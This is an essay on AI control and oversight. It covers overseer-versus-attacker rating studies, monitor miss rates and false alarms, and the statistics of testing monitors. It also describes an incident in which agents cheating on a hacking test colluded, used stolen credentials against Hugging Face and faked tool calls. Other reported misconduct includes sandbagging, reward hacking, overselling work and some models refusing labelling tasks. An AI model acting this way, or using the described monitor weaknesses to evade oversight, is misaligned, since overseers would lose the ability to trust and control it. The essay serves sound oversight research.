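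The low success rates reflect how far the first Guard is behind. In three of the four games, general progress helped Guards more than Houdinis, so the Guards' position in those games should get better if both sides improve together.

In the backdoor game, more capable Houdinis gained mostly because they wrote working backdoors more often. When a backdoor worked, a more capable Houdini was no more likely to get it past the Guard. The backdoors were fairly simple ones in single programs, and many would have been obvious to people.

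The success rates are also projections. The tested models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so a 400-point gap is wider than any in the data. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers only instructed them to deceive.

Engels and colleagues didn't train any model to oversee or to evade oversight. Their projections therefore assume that neither side has specialised data and that how well a model plays depends only on its general ability. Under these assumptions, an attacker with much greater general ability than its overseer can defeat most oversight without having better data.

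Specialised training could raise the Guard's rating in the game without changing its general rating. A Guard that wins 10% of single games is about 382 points behind its opponent. Adding 200 points to its game rating would raise its chance of winning to 26%, and adding the full 382 would raise it to 50%. Rosu and Wang's small auditor matched a much larger model after training, which suggests that such gains are possible, but that result doesn't show how many points training would add here. The Houdinis could also improve with training, as the attackers in self-play did.

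### Data, ability and access

AI control means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm even if they try to, often by having other AI systems watch them. Control can fail because the overseers had too little training data, are less capable than the model they watch, or can't see enough of what it does. The lack of data is probably the smallest of these problems at present.

Overseers' lack of ability seems to matter more than any disadvantage in data. The rating study found that overseers had low success rates even when attackers had no special data. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, more capable models were generally better at detecting sabotage, without any training on the task. Developers can narrow the ability gap by using their newest models as monitors, but those models may share blind spots with the models they watch.

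Access to more information about an agent can also make up for missing data. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that weak monitors got better at catching misbehaviour by stronger agents when given more computing time to think, and that they improved faster if they could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and passing its new reasoning to the monitor also helped. None of these improvements required new labels. *ScopeJudge* shows the value of access even more clearly, since the typical judge caught almost no violations until it could see what the user had authorised.

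But AISI expects overseers to lose access to models' reasoning, and data would then matter more. Taylor (2026), in a summary also titled *Loss of Oversight*, describes two main options for replacing that access. One is to use tools that read a model's internal activity, which are promising but not yet mature enough. The other is to train models to be more honest or to be better monitors. Many of the experts AISI interviewed thought this training could become central to oversight with enough effort, but they disagreed about whether it would carry over to real use, because a model might behave well only while in training. If developers come to depend on trained overseers, they will need many more examples of concealed misbehaviour, which are the scarcest kind of data.

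Data is already the main obstacle to measuring oversight. A better model or more access can lower a monitor's miss rate, but developers can't measure the improvement without confirmed cases, including some that monitors and reviewers would ordinarily miss.

The attackers' lack of feedback may not last either. Taylor notes that future AI systems might keep updating their weights between sessions, or store memories in a form that people can't read. Such a system could use what it learned from a successful, undetected attack in its next task, while the overseer would still have no record of having missed the attack.

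## What still depends on human judgement

Programs and models can produce most of the examples an overseer trains on. People still have to decide what counts as misbehaviour, check that automatic judges apply that definition correctly, and find real cases to test the overseer on. These jobs take far fewer labels than training does, but the labels have to be accurate.

### Deciding what counts as misbehaviour

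Zhang's study of real coding sessions shows how many decisions go into one measurement. After reading individual sessions, the researchers chose to count monitor evasion and overselling (an agent making its work sound more complete or better tested than it is). Claude Fable turned a rough description of each behaviour into detailed instructions for a judge model, and the researchers rewrote the instructions where needed. They ran the judge on 100 random sessions, checked the cases it called severe and revised the instructions again. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements.

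The finished instructions include decisions that no program could make. Under these instructions, an agent that reports "all endpoints working" and corrects itself three turns later has still oversold its work. Another agent repaired a missing menu link, couldn't see the page because it was behind a login, and listed the link under "Verified working". The instructions count this as overselling, but not severe overselling, and mark it as a tough call, meaning that repeated judgements would split about evenly. Another team could reasonably draw the line elsewhere and get a different rate of overselling from the same sessions.

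*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes applying a standard from setting one. Developers can automate applying it once they have validated the checks, but people or institutions keep the authority to set and revise it. This is mainly because someone has to answer for the rules, even if a model might write better ones than a committee. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline didn't offer, a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

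Li and colleagues also give a short proof that some verdicts need information from outside the record. If two sessions leave identical records but only one departed from its goal, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, and adding more such monitors doesn't help. For example, a made-up reference in a paper can look exactly like a real one, though a literature search can check whether it exists without a person's help. But if an agent deletes a folder after its user gave permission in a phone call, only the people on the call can confirm that permission was given.

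### Tasks on which people err systematically

People can set a standard and still be bad at applying it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from AISI, consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next model is safe. The result is an overall estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. The paper assumes that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either, and argues that the estimate could still be badly wrong:

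1. Reaching the estimate involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately altered model reveals about an ordinary one.
2. Agents trained on people's verdicts learn to produce work that people approve of, including work with errors that people tend to miss.
3. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here, a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.
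4. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and human approval alone can't train them to.

Combining evidence is one of the hardest of these tasks. Suppose ten studies test whether a model is scheming, and each gives a reassuring result 80% of the time for an honest model and 40% of the time for a scheming one. If all ten results are reassuring and the studies' errors are independent, a 50% initial probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies depend on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming model pass as easily as an honest one. The same results then leave a 9% probability of scheming. A reviewer who checked the studies one by one wouldn't find the problem, because each result is reported accurately.

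Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Training for approval concentrates errors where reviewers don't look. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to make the same errors. Agents can also produce more research than anyone has time to read, and some of their arguments may eventually be beyond human understanding.

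These reasons are plausible, but they are mostly predictions. The paper cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. That finding shows that such errors are common, but does not show that they are hard to catch. Bowkis and colleagues say many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

The best reply is that people usually lack time, not ability. The blog post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could eventually understand most single actions by early powerful models, but that checking every action this thoroughly would cost too much. If larger models also learn more from each label, developers might do best to collect far fewer labels and spend days on each. The extra time would help with code review, since a reviewer with a week can trace what a change does. It would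 help less with the ten studies, because experts can disagree for years about an assumption the studies share, and a larger panel doesn't help if its members make the same mistake.

Many oversight tasks also have clearer criteria than alignment research does. The penetration testers who labelled *ScopeJudge* agreed on most actions, and a reviewer doesn't need a theory of scheming to see that an agent disabled an assertion. AISI's argument is therefore a much more serious problem for overseers that judge research than for monitors that look for cheating on tests.

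Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on fuzzy tasks whose answers someone knows. Non-experts could judge work that experts can mark reliably, or agents could continue a research project that finished after their training cutoff. Such tests would show which methods help people judge better, but not whether those methods work on questions that no expert can answer.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

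This problem arose in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened.

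The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. If the average transcript held two million tokens, one person would need about 65 working years to read all the transcripts. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large teams of other agents. This used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free.

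The analysis agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, when an attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change at Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have been too harsh because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was a message board used by its fellow attackers.

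GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident of noticing if it had. Spot checks were difficult because short passages made little sense out of context, and the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and often didn't highlight the most important findings.

The investigators could check some of the results against known answers. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and tested the estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also tried to trace 100 random messages back to the agents that had sent them, to see how complete the transcripts were. A few dozen known answers helped a lot with factual questions like these, but the investigators had no similar way to check whether a summary was too charitable.

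At least 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls the agents had faked. All the fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. A thorough forgery might leave no sign in the transcript, which is the situation in Li and colleagues' proof.

METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. It also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without the agents, so the investigators had to accept a partly unreliable account to have much of one at all.

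### Testing AI auditors against human labels

METR's experience led Hall and Thompson to test how far people can rely on such analysis. They reran METR's earlier tests on MALT with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. Different instructions might have avoided the refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept close to METR's wording so the results would be comparable.

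The strongest auditors caught most of the misbehaviour at a 5% false alarm rate. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking and that catch rates for sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%.

The sandbagging figures may be too optimistic, because METR produced those cases by telling a model to underperform. METR (2025) found that monitors needed to read the model's reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but that reading it made little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects that much sandbagging never shows in the agent's actions. A model that underperformed for its own reasons, and didn't write them down, could be much harder to catch than the test cases.

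OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A 5% false alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of transcripts were bad. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

The second use works because known errors can be subtracted. If an auditor flags a share $s$ of transcripts, with miss rate $m$ and false alarm rate $f$, the share that is really bad is

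$$p=\frac{s-f}{1-m-f}$$

Suppose an auditor misses 20% of bad transcripts, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 8% of all transcripts. Then 4% of transcripts are bad. If the false alarm rate is actually 5.1%, the estimate falls by about 0.13 percentage points, which hardly matters when 4% of transcripts are bad. But when one in 10,000 is bad, that error is 13 times the true rate. The method therefore suits common misbehaviour like cheating on tests, and even there it depends on people having measured the auditor's miss rate and false alarm rate.

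### Ten bad actions in a million

Suppose agents take a million actions, ten of which are bad, and a monitor catches 95% of bad actions with a 1% false alarm rate. On average it catches 9.5 of the ten, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,990, so reviewers get about 10,000 flags, almost all of them false alarms. The table shows how reviewers' workload changes with the false alarm rate, assuming each flag takes ten minutes to review.

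| False alarm rate | False alarms | Flags that are real | Time to review all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% | 8,300 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,700 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 170 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% | 3 hours |

In the 1% row, one person would need about ten months to review the flags. A large company could afford that, but a reviewer who sees a thousand harmless flags for each real one may stop checking carefully before the real one arrives.

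Developers can rank the flagged cases and read only the worst. That is how a person found the two saboteur models that Anthropic's automated auditor had failed to expose by itself. Developers can also add AI filters, but each filter may discard real cases along with false alarms. If a monitor flags 95% of attacks, later filters keep 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 90% of what reaches them, the whole system catches 68% of attacks.

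Outsiders can't currently do this calculation for any AI company. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only obvious cases, this result doesn't show whether the monitor catches subtle ones. GovAI recommends that companies publish how many synthetic attacks reach human reviewers and how many of those the reviewers escalate. With the second figure, outsiders could assess the reviewers as well as the software.

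### How many real cases a test needs

A false alarm rate is fairly cheap to measure, because almost every ordinary transcript is harmless and people only have to check the flagged ones. Measuring a miss rate takes confirmed cases of misbehaviour. If a monitor's true miss rate is $m$, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. A monitor that catches all $n$ could still have a miss rate as high as the value that makes this chance 5%:

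$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 cases and no misses, the bound is about 1% at 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one or two, it takes more cases to support the same claim:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
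| Miss rate below 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |

These numbers are small compared with training sets. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on roughly 7,300 human-written critiques, and the largest training set in *AutoMonitor-Bench* had 153,581 examples. But training examples can be synthetic, repetitive and sometimes wrong. In a test, if just 1% of the "bad" cases are really harmless, a perfect monitor will appear to miss 1% of them, so the test can't be used to confirm a miss rate below 1%.

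MALT has 103 natural examples of reward hacking. If a monitor caught all of them and the cases were independent, its miss rate would be below about 3%. MALT has no natural examples of sandbagging, so it can't be used to set an upper limit on the miss rate for that behaviour. Each kind of misbehaviour needs its own test, and showing a miss rate below 1% for ten kinds would take about 3,000 confirmed cases, more than all the transcripts that people reviewed for MALT.

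Independence is a demanding condition too. If 300 cases come in 30 groups of ten similar ones, statisticians estimate the number of independent cases they are worth as

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{300}{1+(10-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 to 1. At $\rho=0.5$, the 300 cases are worth about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to over 5%. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would make an impressive dataset, but for this purpose they may be closer to one case than to 700.

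A miss rate per transcript also leaves out some misbehaviour. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some failures become visible only when someone compares several transcripts. If an attack is split across many sessions that each look harmless, there is no single bad transcript for a monitor to catch or miss.

Reading random transcripts doesn't solve the shortage. Suppose reviewers spent 500 hours reading 3,000 transcripts that a monitor had passed as harmless, and found nothing wrong. They could conclude that fewer than one in 1,000 passed transcripts is bad. If the monitor passed a million transcripts, it could still have missed nearly 1,000 bad ones, even if it caught only ten.

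### Incident data and expert time

The largest supply of real cases is inside AI companies. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September. If a few per cent of those were distinct, serious cases, the companies' pooled cases would be enough to test monitors on several kinds of misbehaviour, including tricks that one company's agents use and another's don't.

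But companies have reasons not to share transcripts, which reveal how they train their models. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim snippets of agents' reasoning into the public version of METR's private report. METR's investigators also knew that a harsh report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. Publishing the cases would also spoil them as tests. A trusted outside body could avoid both problems by keeping the transcripts secret and running each company's monitor on them.

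Someone would still have to establish what happened in each case. The Decoder reports that METR is calling for independent investigations into the root causes of agent misbehaviour. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of a model's training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Such investigations produce well-documented cases, but slowly. The Hugging Face investigation took six days on site and $400,000 of computing for one incident.

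Paying experts costs less than this suggests when the cases already exist. If three experts each spent 90 minutes per record on 300 records, the work would take 1,350 hours, or about eight months for one person. That would be enough to confirm most reward hacks, because the evidence is in the transcript. It wouldn't be enough for concealed sabotage, since reviewers in the study by Shenoy and colleagues also had 90 minutes per record and failed to identify most of it. For those cases, developers need the saboteur's own notes, as in that study, or evidence from outside the record, such as a rerun of the experiment that gives a different result.
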